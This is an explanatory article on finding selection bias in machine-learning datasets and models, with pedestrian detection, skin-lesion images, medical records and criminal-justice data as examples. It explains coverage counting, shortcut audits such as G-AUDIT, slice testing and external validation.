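Good coverage of pairs guarantees little about larger combinations. Each image contains six pairs, so nine well-chosen images could cover all 54 pairs but only nine of the 81 full combinations. Any empty pair, however, leaves nine full combinations empty. The dataset above has no foggy dusks or foggy nights, so it is missing at least 18 of the 81.

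With k conditions of v values each, the number of t-way combinations is v to the power t, multiplied by the number of ways to choose t conditions from k. For three values per condition, the totals are:

| Conditions | Pairs | Triples | Full combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54 | 108 | 81 |
| 10 | 405 | 3,240 | 59,049 |
| 20 | 1,710 | 30,780 | about 3.5 billion |

A million images can fill at most a million of those 3.5 billion cells, so when there are many conditions, engineers have to check combinations of two or three at a time instead. The totals also depend on how finely engineers divide each condition. They have to sort continuous quantities such as distance into bins before counting them, as *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate* (2023) points out, and narrower bins leave more cells empty for the same images.

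The same counting can compare two datasets. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proposed a measure called *set difference combinatorial coverage*, which is the share of combinations in one dataset that are absent from another. If the test set contains 50 different pairs and four of them never occur in the training data, the value is 4/50 = 0.08. A value of 0 means that every combination in the test set also occurs in the training data, and a value of 1 means that none of them do. Engineers can also compare recordings from the first weeks of use with the training data to list the combinations that the cars encounter but the training data lack.

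### How many cases are enough

The method comes from software testing, where one occurrence of a combination is usually enough because a program that fails on it will fail every time. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*, point out that a model learns from repetition, so a single example may not affect its behaviour. In a pilot study with several simple learning algorithms and one public dataset, they found that uneven frequencies could lower or raise performance, and that adding data did not always remove the effect. An uneven table is therefore a reason to look closer, but it doesn't by itself predict how well the model will perform.

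*Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) sets a minimum number of cases for each combination and gives about 30 as a rule of thumb. By that standard, the 15 pedestrians on rainy nights are too few. Even 30 is a small number for a safety argument, because a detector that finds all 30 pedestrians could still have a true miss rate of up to about 10%, at 95% confidence.

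They also introduce a way to keep the list of gaps short. If there are too few rainy nights, there must also be too few rainy nights in the countryside. They therefore report only each *maximal uncovered pattern*, a combination that has too few cases but would have enough if any one of its conditions were removed. In the table, these are rainy night, foggy dusk and foggy night. Each stands for 16 patterns (itself and every more specific version), so the list has three lines instead of 48.

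Even this list can become unmanageable. Asudeh and colleagues construct a dataset of n records with n yes-or-no attributes in which the number of maximal patterns grows exponentially. With 20 records and 20 attributes, there are 184,776. Their paper gives a lower bound of 2ⁿ, which is too high (over a million in this case), but the growth is still exponential. Finding the smallest set of new cases that fills the gaps is also computationally hard, so they use an approximate method that relies on one new case being able to help fill several gaps. In practice, the weather will often matter more than the algorithm, because data collectors have to wait for conditions such as fog at night.

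Someone who knows the subject has to read the list, because some of the missing combinations are impossible or nearly so, such as teenagers with graduate degrees, an example from Asudeh and colleagues. Other gaps matter a great deal. In a dataset of criminal records, Asudeh and colleagues found that a classifier with acceptable performance on a random test set could do badly on minority groups, and that filling the gaps improved its performance on those groups.

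### How selection creates shortcuts

Even when a dataset contains plenty of every kind of case, a model trained on it can learn a *shortcut*, which is a cue that predicts the label in the dataset but not in deployment. Selection often creates shortcuts when developers pool data from sources that have different mixes of cases and record them differently.

The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026) describes a dataset of skin images from two clinics, one specialised in cancer and one for general dermatology. They used different imaging systems, and rulers appeared often in the cancer clinic's images because staff use them to track the growth of tumours. Some hypothetical numbers show what happens when developers combine the two:

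| | Cancer clinic | General clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Malignant | 600 | 50 |
| With a ruler | 800 | 100 |
| With a ruler and malignant | 480 | 5 |

Within each clinic, the presence of a ruler does not help predict malignancy. At the cancer clinic 60% of lesions are malignant with or without a ruler, and at the general clinic 5% are. But in the pooled dataset, 485 of the 900 images with a ruler show a malignant lesion (54%), compared with 165 of the 1,100 without (15%). The camera is an even stronger cue. A model that ignored the lesion and called every image from the cancer clinic's camera malignant would be right for 600 malignant and 950 benign images, an accuracy of 77.5%. It would score about the same on a random test split, because the test images come from the same two cameras.

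Mathias Unberath of Johns Hopkins University, who helped develop the tool in the article's title, asks readers to imagine the same model on a smartphone. The photos would contain no ruler, and the quality of the camera would be unrelated to the disease. Without these cues, which it had relied on, the model could give a patient with melanoma a reassuringly low score.

Pooling the two clinics' data would create the shortcut even if each clinic had contributed a perfect random sample of its own patients. Treatment can also create a shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube called a chest drain, so a model trained on hospital X-rays can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapse. It can then miss the untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

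Trying to fix the pedestrian detector's dataset could introduce a new shortcut. If the engineers hired volunteers to walk along dark roads, they would probably give them reflective vests. Most night pedestrians in the enlarged dataset would then wear vests, and a detector could learn that a bright strip at chest height means a person. The share of night images would look much better, but people in dark coats would be as hard to detect as before.

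### Ranking the suspects with G-AUDIT

A dataset may record dozens of attributes, from the patient's age to the make of the camera, and any of them could be a shortcut. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) developed G-AUDIT to decide which to investigate first. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reports that the method has since appeared in a journal.

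The method is based on the two conditions a cue must meet to become a shortcut: it must help predict the label, and the model must be able to detect it in the input. A clinic's name may predict cancer perfectly, but the model can't use it if the images contain no trace of it. An easily visible watermark doesn't help the model predict the label if it appears equally often on malignant and benign images.

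Let Y be the label, X the input and A a recorded attribute, such as the clinic. The first step is to calculate the attribute's *utility*, which is the mutual information between attribute and label:

utility = MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the diagnosis before the attribute is known, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. In the two-clinic example, H(Y) is 0.91 bits. Knowing the clinic reduces it to 0.63 bits, so the clinic's utility is 0.28 bits. Knowing only whether there is a ruler reduces it to 0.78 bits, so the ruler's utility is 0.13 bits. G-AUDIT also normalises these values and adjusts them for chance agreement, so that attributes with different numbers of categories can be compared.

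The second step measures *detectability*, which is the mutual information between the true attribute and its prediction, MI(A; Â). The auditors train models to predict the attribute from the input, using cross-validation so that the prediction for each case comes from a model that never trained on it.

There is a complication when the label shapes the input, as cancer shapes the look of a lesion. If most images from one clinic show cancer, a model can guess the clinic by recognising cancer, and the clinic will seem visible in images that contain no trace of it. G-AUDIT therefore trains separate models for malignant and benign cases. This does not fully solve the problem if each model simply guesses the clinic that is more common for its label, because the pooled predictions will then match the true clinic more often than chance would allow. Balanced training reduces this risk. An earlier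 version of the method, Data AUDIT, avoids it by holding the label fixed in the final calculation as well:

CMI(Â; A | Y) = H(Â | Y) − H(Â | A, Y)

Auditors should not separate cases by label when the input influences the label. For example, a patient's condition influences whether the patient dies, so death is a collider, and looking only at patients who died would create false associations like those in Berkson's hospital.

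Finally, the auditors plot each attribute's utility against its detectability and start with those that score high on both.

### What the audits found

Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a public collection with 25,331 training images of skin lesions that they sorted into malignant and benign:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
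| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The top three attributes describe the file rather than the patient. Image height, for example, can identify the camera or the clinic. The original height remained detectable even after the researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions, so other traces of each image's origin must have survived in the picture.

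Skin colour has a utility of zero, which means that it does not help to predict malignancy in this dataset. A model could still do badly on dark skin because it saw few examples, a problem that coverage counts can find but this method cannot. The researchers also left out every image with a missing attribute, which is itself a selection step. If one clinic tended to leave fields blank, the audit covered less of its data.

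The second dataset consisted of 5,201 short passages from medical records, which annotators had checked for language that stigmatises patients. The medical specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex in two of the three tasks, the ones on compliance with medical advice and on descriptions of appearance or behaviour. But specialty can stand in for race or sex. In these records, all obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female and about 95% of paediatric patients were Black, so a model that relied on specialty could still treat groups differently.

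For the third, they used 34,386 intensive-care records and the task of predicting death. Many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an absent temperature reading. These are easy to detect because the table given to the model shows which values are missing, but they can mislead a model because hospitals differ in when they take measurements. The researchers also trained a model to predict death and tested how well each attribute could be recovered from its internal representation. Across six types of audit model, the rank correlation between these results and the detectability scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.92. The scores therefore reflect what a trained model picks up, although a model can represent an attribute without using it for its predictions.

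It is hard to judge from utility and detectability how much harm a cue could do, so G-AUDIT includes an optional calibration. The auditors add an artificial cue that is always detectable, such as a watermark, and vary how strongly it correlates with the label. They train a model on each version and test it on images in which the cue always indicates the wrong label. For the skin images, a cue with the utility of the top attributes could lower the AUC by about 0.2, a large loss on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is a worst case, because in a new clinic a cue will more often disappear than reverse, and the loss would then probably be smaller.

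### Testing the method with planted cues

The best evidence for the approach comes from experiments in which researchers planted the cue themselves and so knew the right answer. In *Data AUDIT*, Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) altered images from HAM10000, a collection of skin images from two sites. They used 7,387 of its images after removing repeated pictures of the same lesion.

They first compressed 1,000 images, more of them malignant than benign, strongly enough that the damage was certain to be visible. They then trained models on the resulting data and tested them on images where the association between compression and malignancy was reversed. As the association in the training data grew stronger, the models' performance fell rapidly until it was worse than guessing.

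In the next experiment, the researchers invented an attribute that correlated with the diagnosis to varying degrees but left the images unchanged, so there was no cue to find. Models could still predict the attribute well above chance because they could detect the disease. An auditor who looked only at prediction accuracy would have raised a false alarm. The measure that holds the diagnosis fixed correctly gave values consistent with zero.

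The researchers tested the limit of the method's sensitivity by adding random noise of decreasing strength, down to levels that people cannot see. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the noise was almost perfectly detectable. At 0.01, the method still detected it, although a model could identify noisy images only moderately well (AUC 0.71). At 0.001, neither the method nor the model (AUC 0.53) detected it.

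They then tested 36 combinations of artefact type and strength of association, and the method detected the artefact in 32. The four misses all involved very mild compression, which had practically no effect on the models' performance. Among artefacts with the same utility, the more detectable ones tended to do more damage, with rank correlations (Kendall's τ) between 0.72 and 0.80.

In the unaltered HAM10000 images, the strongest potential shortcut was the site that supplied the image, followed by skin colour, rulers and marks from gentian violet, a purple dye. Pavlak and colleagues believe they were the first to document the site as a potential shortcut. The result is consistent with the importance of image size in ISIC 2019, but the two findings are not independent, because ISIC 2019 includes the HAM10000 images.

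The experiments show that the method finds planted cues and that models use such cues when they are strong. They don't show that any model trained on the original images relied on the site or the image height. A high rank suggests only that a model might use a cue, and that cue may be legitimate. Pavlak and colleagues left age out of their ranking, for example, because the risk of skin cancer rises with age and a doctor would take age into account. Someone with medical knowledge has to judge whether a cue is legitimate, and the trained model has to be tested to see whether a suspected cue does any harm.

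### Recognising a dataset by its images or text

The site's high rank is an example of what computer vision researchers have known for years. If a model can tell which dataset an image comes from, the datasets must differ, probably because of how people selected and processed the images.

Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros made this experiment famous in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011). They trained a classifier to assign images to one of 12 well-known datasets. It was right 39% of the time, against about 8% for guessing. Some of this was expected because the datasets had different purposes, but differences in subject matter did not explain all of it. When the researchers used only pictures of cars from five datasets, accuracy was 61%, against 20% for guessing.

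Later datasets were far larger and more varied, and their creators hoped this would make them less distinctive. Zhuang Liu and Kaiming He tested this in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) with three huge collections of internet images, YFCC, CC and DataComp. A modern neural network identified which collection a new image came from with 84.7% accuracy, where guessing would give 33%. People averaged about 45% on the same task. Liu and He also split a single collection at random into three pretend datasets. The network could memorise its training images, but it did no better than chance on new ones, so memorisation does not explain its success on the real datasets.

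The signature comes partly from technical properties of the images and partly from their content. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024), Boya Zeng, Yida Yin and Zhuang Liu repeated the task after removing most of the information from the images. A classifier given only an image's average colour was still right about 48% of the time. A classifier given only a written description was right about two-thirds of the time, so the three collections must also differ in what they show.

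Text used to train language models has signatures too. Youssef Mansour and Reinhard Heckel studied large public text collections filtered from the Common Crawl web archive. For three of them, C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, a classifier identified which collection a single passage came from about 75% of the time. The raw material was similar, so differences in filtering and processing probably explain much of the classifier's success. Some of the signature survived when a language model rewrote the passages. It also appeared in text generated by models trained on each collection, so a filter's effects can pass from the data into the model.

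This technique resembles the classifier two-sample test, except that neither dataset is the reference. High accuracy means that at least one of them differs from the target population, but it can't be used to tell which one or whether the difference matters. Low accuracy doesn't rule out a gap that both datasets share. For example, if two suppliers of driving data both filmed only during working hours, their images could be indistinguishable and both would lack night scenes.

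This method is most useful when applied to the parts of a single dataset. The engineers could train a classifier to predict which supplier, city or camera each image came from, then check whether the share of images with pedestrians varies by source. If the classifier easily recognises one supplier's images and nearly all of them contain a pedestrian, the dataset has the same flaw as the two-clinic collection.

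### Describing gaps in terms of size, position and brightness

Counting how often each condition appears in a dataset requires labels for every condition, and adding them by hand is expensive. *Does the dataset meet your expectations?* (Parthasarathy and Johansson, 2020), from the vehicle maker Volvo Group and Chalmers University of Technology, proposes simulating the images a dataset should contain and using a classifier to identify the unfamiliar ones.

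They demonstrated this on 50,000 hand-drawn circles and squares, labelled only by shape. They first specified that the dataset should include shapes between 30 and 120 pixels wide, at every position where the shape fits on the canvas, and across a set range of brightness. They then generated artificial shapes covering these ranges, trained a classifier on the real dataset to tell circles from squares, and ran it on the artificial shapes. Where the classifier was unsure, the real dataset probably had few similar examples. Finally, they used SHAP, a method based on the fair division of gains in game theory, to divide responsibility for each uncertain result among size, position and brightness. This gives engineers a description they can act on, for example that small shapes near the edge are rare.

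Circles and squares are simple enough to measure automatically, so Parthasarathy and Johansson could check the answer. The dataset did consist overwhelmingly of large, bright shapes in the middle of the canvas. Their best classifiers gave a random unfamiliar drawing a lower confidence than a random familiar one about 85% of the time. They assessed the final description by comparing ranges of values, dividing the length covered by only one of two ranges by the length covered by either. This index is 0 for identical ranges and 1 for ranges that don't overlap. It averaged 0.57 between the expected and real ranges, and the best estimate from simulation reduced this to 0.27. That estimate was fairly close on position but worse on brightness.

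The index ignores how often each value occurs. Parthasarathy and Johansson chose this simplification because ranges are easier to specify than frequencies. A driving dataset with 5% night images would pass, because its range includes night. The method also depends on the simulator. If artificial rain looks unlike real rain, a classifier will be unsure about it no matter how many rainy images the dataset has. Parthasarathy and Johansson recognise that realistic scenes will be much harder to simulate than circles, and the experiment does not show how well the method would work on images of streets at night.

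### Attributes nobody recorded

Coverage counts and G-AUDIT can examine only recorded attributes. If the night volunteers' vests are not recorded, neither method will flag them. Dataset classification can reveal that two sources differ in some unrecorded way, but people still have to identify the difference.

An easy way to find misleading cues is to look at a random sample of images. A sample of 100 has a more than 99% chance of including at least one image with a cue that appears in 5% of the dataset. For a cue in 1% of the images, the chance is about 63%, and a sample of 300 raises it to 95%. Once someone notices the vests, annotators can record them for a larger sample and the engineers can calculate their utility and detectability. People cannot see faint noise from a particular sensor, so it also helps to keep the technical details of every file, including the camera, its settings and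 the software that processed the image.

Cases that are entirely missing from a dataset are harder to find. If no one in the dataset uses a wheelchair and no column records mobility aids, counting examples by category or looking through the images won't reveal the gap. Engineers will find it only if they ask what is missing, perhaps with help from accident reports or wheelchair users.

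## Testing the trained model on groups, conditions and sites

Searching a dataset can reveal that it has few night scenes, or that its night pedestrians nearly all wear reflective vests. To learn whether such a flaw does harm, engineers have to run the trained model on the underrepresented cases and count its errors. They measure its performance on *slices* of the test data, which are subsets whose cases share a property, such as pedestrians at night or patients of one hospital. A high error rate on a slice suggests selection bias but does not prove it, because some cases are hard for any model.

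### Slices from the hazard analysis

The first slices should come from the hazard analysis, in which engineers list the ways their system could injure someone. For the pedestrian detector, the list might include missing a child who runs out between parked cars and missing a person in dark clothes on an unlit road. The engineers should set a maximum miss rate for each slice before they see any results, so that nobody can later pick the slices on which the detector happened to do well.

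They also need enough cases in each slice. If the detector's true miss rate on a slice is p, it will find n pedestrians in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest miss rate compatible with a perfect result is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

A detector that finds all 300 pedestrians in a slice could therefore still miss about 1% of such people. In a random test of 10,000 pedestrians, a perfect result means very different things for common and rare slices:

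| Slice's share of the test | Cases | Highest plausible miss rate after no misses |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3% | 300 | 1% |
| 1% | 100 | 3% |
| 0.2% | 20 | 14% |

The last row is the earlier example of pedestrians on unlit roads in heavy rain. To show that the detector misses fewer than 0.1% of these people, the engineers would need to test it on about 3,000 of them without a single miss. A random sample would have to contain 1.5 million pedestrians to include that many.

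If the detector misses one person, the engineers need about 475 cases instead of 300 to show a miss rate below 1%, and if it misses two, they need about 630. A small test can also fail a good detector. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the permitted maximum, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 cases without a miss. With 2,000 cases, the engineers can allow up to 12 misses, and the same detector will pass about 79% of the time.

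These calculations require independent cases, which in practice means counting encounters, not images. Pai analyses an aircraft system that examines 12 successive images and confirms a No Entry sign only if enough of them contain a detection. Suppose it needs six detections and the model misses the sign in 20% of images. If the misses are independent, the system overlooks about 0.4% of signs, but if the model misses the same fifth of signs in every image, the system overlooks 20%. Pai points out that a model that has stopped learning always gives the same response to the same input, so its errors are systematic. Selection bias makes the worse case more likely, because if a kind of sign was absent from the training data, the model may miss it in all 12 images.

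### What audits of pedestrian detectors found

Several researchers have measured how often published pedestrian detectors miss different groups of people. The most consistent finding is that detectors miss children more often than adults. Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, compared 33 detection methods on 589 pedestrians in the test set of INRIA, a collection of photographs from streets and other urban places. Of these methods, 27, including the 24 best, had a higher miss rate for children than for adults. On average, the miss rate for children was 1.3 times as high.

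Only 7% of these pedestrians, or about 41, were children. Brandão's significance test (p = 0.043) compares methods, but all 33 methods processed the same few children, so the test can't establish that the gap would hold for other children.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) used far more data in *Bias Behind the Wheel*. They labelled pedestrians in four sets of street images by apparent age and gender, and tested eight detectors on 591 children and 19,524 adults. In the revised version of their paper, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults on average. The gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset.

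The detectors missed women and men at similar rates by day, but at night they missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men. The difference at night was significant for six of the eight detectors. The detectors also missed 63.2% of children at night, although that figure comes from only 71 children.

The evidence that pedestrian detectors miss darker-skinned people more often is weaker than news reports suggested. Those reports repeated a gap of 7.5 percentage points between darker- and lighter-skinned pedestrians from an early version of the paper by Li and colleagues. In the revised version, the average gap is 0.4 points and not significant. Three of the eight detectors show a significant difference, but they missed lighter-skinned pedestrians more often.

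Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, had found that detectors performed worse on darker skin in BDD100K, the driving dataset from which Li and colleagues also took their skin-colour data. The two results are compatible because the studies used different criteria for a correct detection. A detector draws a box around each person, and researchers measure its overlap with the correct box by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. Li and colleagues accepted a detection if the overlap exceeded 50%. At that threshold, Wilson and colleagues also found almost no gap, with an average precision (a score that penalises both misses and false alarms) of 92.0% for lighter-skinned pedestrians and 91.4% for darker-skinned ones. When they required an overlap of 75%, the scores fell to 67.1% and 55.9%. The detectors apparently found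 both groups about equally well but placed less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people, which could still make a car misjudge a person's distance.

Even the gap in box accuracy is uncertain, because the validation set contained only 100 darker-skinned pedestrians. Wilson and colleagues calculated that confirming a true gap of five points would take about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned people. Their formula is conservative, but they knew of no academic driving dataset that was large enough. The gap reversed at night, but that result is based on only 15 darker-skinned pedestrians.

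The audits also use selected samples. Annotators can't judge the age or skin colour of a distant figure in the dark, so Li and colleagues labelled only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them. Wilson and colleagues included only pedestrians whose bounding boxes had an area of at least 10,000 pixels. The comparisons therefore leave out the people who are hardest to see, and probably in most danger.

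### Whether the training data caused the gaps

None of these audits trained the same detector on datasets with different shares of children, as Larrazabal and colleagues did with men and women in X-rays. Without such an experiment, a shortage of children in the training data is only one plausible cause.

Brandão considers it likely that detectors miss children more often than adults because the training data contain too few children. Children under 15 make up about 18% of the French population but only 7% of the people in INRIA's test set, and Brandão notes that they are often in school during working hours. The pedestrian detector's recording schedule would therefore have left its training data short of children as well as night scenes. But children are also smaller than adults and move less predictably, which makes them harder to detect whatever their share of the data. The gap between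 children and adults was ten points for six methods trained on a combination of INRIA and Caltech images and four points for 21 methods trained on INRIA alone, which suggests that training data matter. However, the two sets of methods may also differ in design, and Brandão did not count the children in their training data.

Li and colleagues favour size as the explanation, since both children and missed pedestrians tend to have small bounding boxes. They did not test this directly by comparing children with adults of the same height in the image. To check whether imbalanced data had distorted their results, they randomly removed up to 80% of the adults from the test data. The gap remained, but this was almost inevitable, because removing adults at random does not change either group's expected miss rate and leaves the training data unchanged.

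Wilson and colleagues came closest to testing whether the training data caused the gap. Their training set contained about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned as darker-skinned pedestrians, so they retrained a detector with two to ten times the weight on the darker-skinned ones. At the strict 75% threshold, the gap shrank from 6.3 points to between 5.1 and 5.8, and precision improved for both groups. The lower total weight of darker-skinned pedestrians in training therefore explains little of the gap. A lack of variety among them could still explain the rest, because reweighting the same 789 people adds no new faces, clothes or streets.

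How often a group appears in the data can't explain every gap in accuracy. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities and compared miss rates by body position. People with straight arms made up 75% of the data, yet their miss rate was 4.9 percentage points higher than that of people with a bent elbow. Of the three views, people seen from behind were the rarest and had the lowest miss rate, while people seen from the side, who are often crossing the road, had the highest. These proportions describe the test data, and the detectors were trained on other datasets, but people with bent elbows seem unlikely to outnumber those with straight arms on any ordinary street.

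The case for the training data is better when it comes to light. Khoshkdahan and colleagues used versions of ALFNet, CSP and MGAN, three specialised pedestrian detectors, that had learned from CityPersons, a dataset of German street scenes. Li and colleagues, who probably used the same versions, describe CityPersons as consisting entirely of daytime images. They also tested general object detectors, which typically learn from broad collections of photographs. The miss rates for adults were:

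| Detector | Type | By day | At night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | General | 4.5% | 7.3% |
| Cascade R-CNN | General | 4.5% | 6.8% |
| ALFNet | Pedestrian | 26.5% | 65.1% |
| CSP | Pedestrian | 28.6% | 63.4% |
| MGAN | Pedestrian | 27.9% | 49.7% |

The miss rates of the two general detectors were about 1.5 or 1.6 times as high at night as by day, and those of the three pedestrian detectors were 1.8 to 2.5 times as high. A lack of night images in training would produce this pattern, but the detectors also differ in design, so the comparison does not prove that the training data caused it.

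### Letting an algorithm find the weak slices

Engineers can choose slices in advance only for properties they have thought of and labelled. *Slice discovery* algorithms look for slices defined by other properties. A typical algorithm converts images that the model has not trained on into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that are similar for similar images. It then clusters the images using both their embeddings and the model's errors, so that some clusters contain similar images that the model often gets wrong. A person looks at such a cluster and tries to describe what its images have in common, for example "pedestrians under bridges".

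*Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) describes a variant particularly relevant to selection bias. It groups test cases by the training examples that most influenced the model's predictions for them. Engineers can then look up these examples and may find, for example, that the model based its predictions for every wheelchair user on a few pictures of bicycles.

Evaluating such algorithms is hard because nobody has a complete list of a real model's weaknesses. *Domino* (2022) proposes running them on many models that each have a known weak slice and counting how often they find it. A common score is Precision@10, which *CB-SLICE* (2026) uses to compare its method with earlier ones. For each known slice, the evaluators take the ten most typical cases from each slice the algorithm returned, calculate the share that belongs to the known slice, and keep the highest share.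 Keeping the highest of many values inflates the score. If a known slice makes up 10% of the data, an algorithm that returned 20 random slices would score about 0.3, so a score is meaningful only when compared with the score of random slices.

Where no known slices exist, researchers often judge an algorithm by whether the cases in each slice resemble one another, a property called *coherence*. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) proposes a measure of coherence and reports that ranking four methods by this measure gave generally the same order as ranking them by precision on known slices.

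However, coherent slices can mislead the people who examine them. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues showed 15 people slices from two leading algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, and asked them to describe where an object-recognition model did badly. A control condition used random samples of the model's errors. The researchers then gathered up to 40 images matching each of the 180 descriptions and measured the model's accuracy on them.

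Participants were right more often with the algorithms' slices than with random errors. But the number of images in a slice that fitted a participant's description had no significant relation to whether the description was correct, and different people often drew different conclusions from the same slice. A description can fit every image in a slice and still be wrong because the algorithm chose those images partly for the model's errors. In the pedestrian example, a slice may consist entirely of missed pedestrians in dark streets, but it leaves out the people in dark streets whom the detector found, and they may be the majority.

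Searching many slices produces false alarms, just as testing many combinations of conditions does. Suppose a detector misses exactly 5% of every kind of pedestrian, so no slice is weak. In a slice of 100 people, it will still miss 11 or more by chance about 1.2% of the time. Among 200 separate slices of this size, there is a 90% probability that at least one will have a miss rate of 11% or higher, more than twice the true rate, and an algorithm that looks for errors will report that slice first.

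The remedy is to search for slices in one part of the data and measure their miss rates in another, much as Johnson and colleagues checked each description on separately gathered images. If the detector's miss rate in the suspicious slice was high only by chance, it will fall back to about 5% on new cases. Splitting the test set evenly halves the data available for each step, so rare slices may require new recordings.

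### How strong a bias must be before an audit detects it

In *Provable Detection of Propagating Sampling Bias in Prediction Models*, Ravishankar, Mo and colleagues (2023) calculated when an audit of a model's predictions can detect a bias in its training data. They considered cases where, within one group, a person's chance of being included in the data depends on the outcome. For example, the training data might contain too many women who were rearrested after release, compared with women who were not.

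Let p be the true probability of the outcome for a person in this group, and let the selection multiply the odds of the outcome by a factor Δ. Given enough biased data, a flexible model will learn the probability

p̃ = Δp / (Δp + 1 − p)

If the true probability is 30% and Δ is 2, the model will predict 46%.

The audit uses Bias Scan, an algorithm that searches groups defined by combinations of attributes, such as women under 25 of any race. For each group, it calculates how likely the actual outcomes in the test data are under two hypotheses. The first is that the model's predictions are right, and the second is that they overstate the odds by the same factor for everyone in the group. The group's score is the logarithm of the ratio of the second likelihood to the first, and the algorithm reports the highest-scoring group.

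Ravishankar and colleagues prove that, in large samples, each test case from the affected group adds on average

log(Δp + 1 − p) − p × log Δ

to the score. With p = 30% and Δ = 2, this is 0.054. They also derive a threshold that the highest score will exceed with a probability of at most 5% if there is no bias:

0.202 × M + 0.523 × 1.645 × √M

Here M is the number of different combinations of attributes in the test data. The following table applies the two formulas to a group with a true probability of 30%, ignoring chance variation in the test outcomes:

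| Combinations (M) | Threshold | Bias (Δ) | Test cases needed from the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28.8 | 2 | 530 |
| 100 | 28.8 | 1.25 | 5,400 |
| 1,000 | 229 | 2 | 4,200 |

Detecting a weaker bias requires many more cases. Searching through more combinations does too, because it produces more false alarms, just as testing 200 slices produces more than testing one. If M stays fixed while the training and test data grow, the probability of detecting any Δ above 1 approaches 100%.

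The proof requires that the model can learn the relation in the biased data, that every combination of attributes in the test data also occurs in the training data, and that no outcome is certain or impossible. Above all, the test data must be unbiased. A test set split at random from the biased data would share the bias, so the audit would find nothing, however large Δ was.

The theorem also does not cover the pedestrian detector's original problem. Ravishankar and colleagues state that a group does not have the kind of bias they study if it has too few cases but the correct relation between inputs and outcomes.

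The researchers tested the theory on records of 7,214 defendants from Broward County, Florida, compiled by the news organisation ProPublica. They trained models to predict whether a person would be arrested again within two years. In the training data only, they over-sampled women who had been rearrested in that period, by factors of up to ten. Once Δ passed the calculated threshold, Bias Scan identified women as the affected group almost perfectly.

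When the researchers over-sampled only white women, the results depended on the type of model. With a random forest, a flexible type of model, the group that the scan found still overlapped about 90% with the true one. With logistic regression, the overlap stayed near 40% even when the bias was very strong. The regression had one term for sex and one for race but none for the two combined, so it raised the predicted risk of all women and all white people by smaller amounts. Adding a term for white women fixed the problem. A model that is too simple can therefore spread a sampling bias to people outside the over-sampled group and make the source of the bias harder to trace.

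A second experiment used 760,489 stops that New York police made between 2008 and 2012 on suspicion that the person was carrying a weapon. As a less biased reference, the researchers took only the stops that had at least a 10% chance of finding a weapon, according to a model based on the location and circumstances. These made up 4.8% of stops but would have found 46% of the weapons. People who were neither Black nor Hispanic accounted for 23% of these stops, compared with 9% of all stops.

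The researchers then trained models to predict whether a stopped person was Black, adding varying amounts of low-probability stops to the training data, and tested them on the reference stops. Bias Scan found the same affected group at every level of added bias, with scores about 16% below those the theory predicted. The true affected group was unknown, so the researchers assumed it was the one the scan found at the highest level. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the score formula than for the scan's ability to identify the affected group. The researchers also acknowledge that the reference stops still reflect where the police chose to patrol.

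### Testing in a different place

Developers need test data free of the bias they are auditing for, so they often use *external validation*, which tests a model on data from a place, time or source that supplied none of its training data. If performance drops, they still have to find out why.

In the best-known medical example, published in 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained neural networks to detect pneumonia using 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A network trained on the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The Indiana figure is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885) because few patients there had pneumonia.

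In this case the researchers could identify a cause. About 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1% of the NIH's, and a network could tell the two sources apart almost perfectly. Ranking patients by source alone predicted pneumonia with an AUC of 0.861. When Zech and colleagues selected training sets in which pneumonia was equally common at both sources, performance in Indiana no longer differed significantly from internal performance. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one source, internal performance improved, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana. Pooling two differently selected datasets had created a shortcut, as in the example of the two skin clinics.

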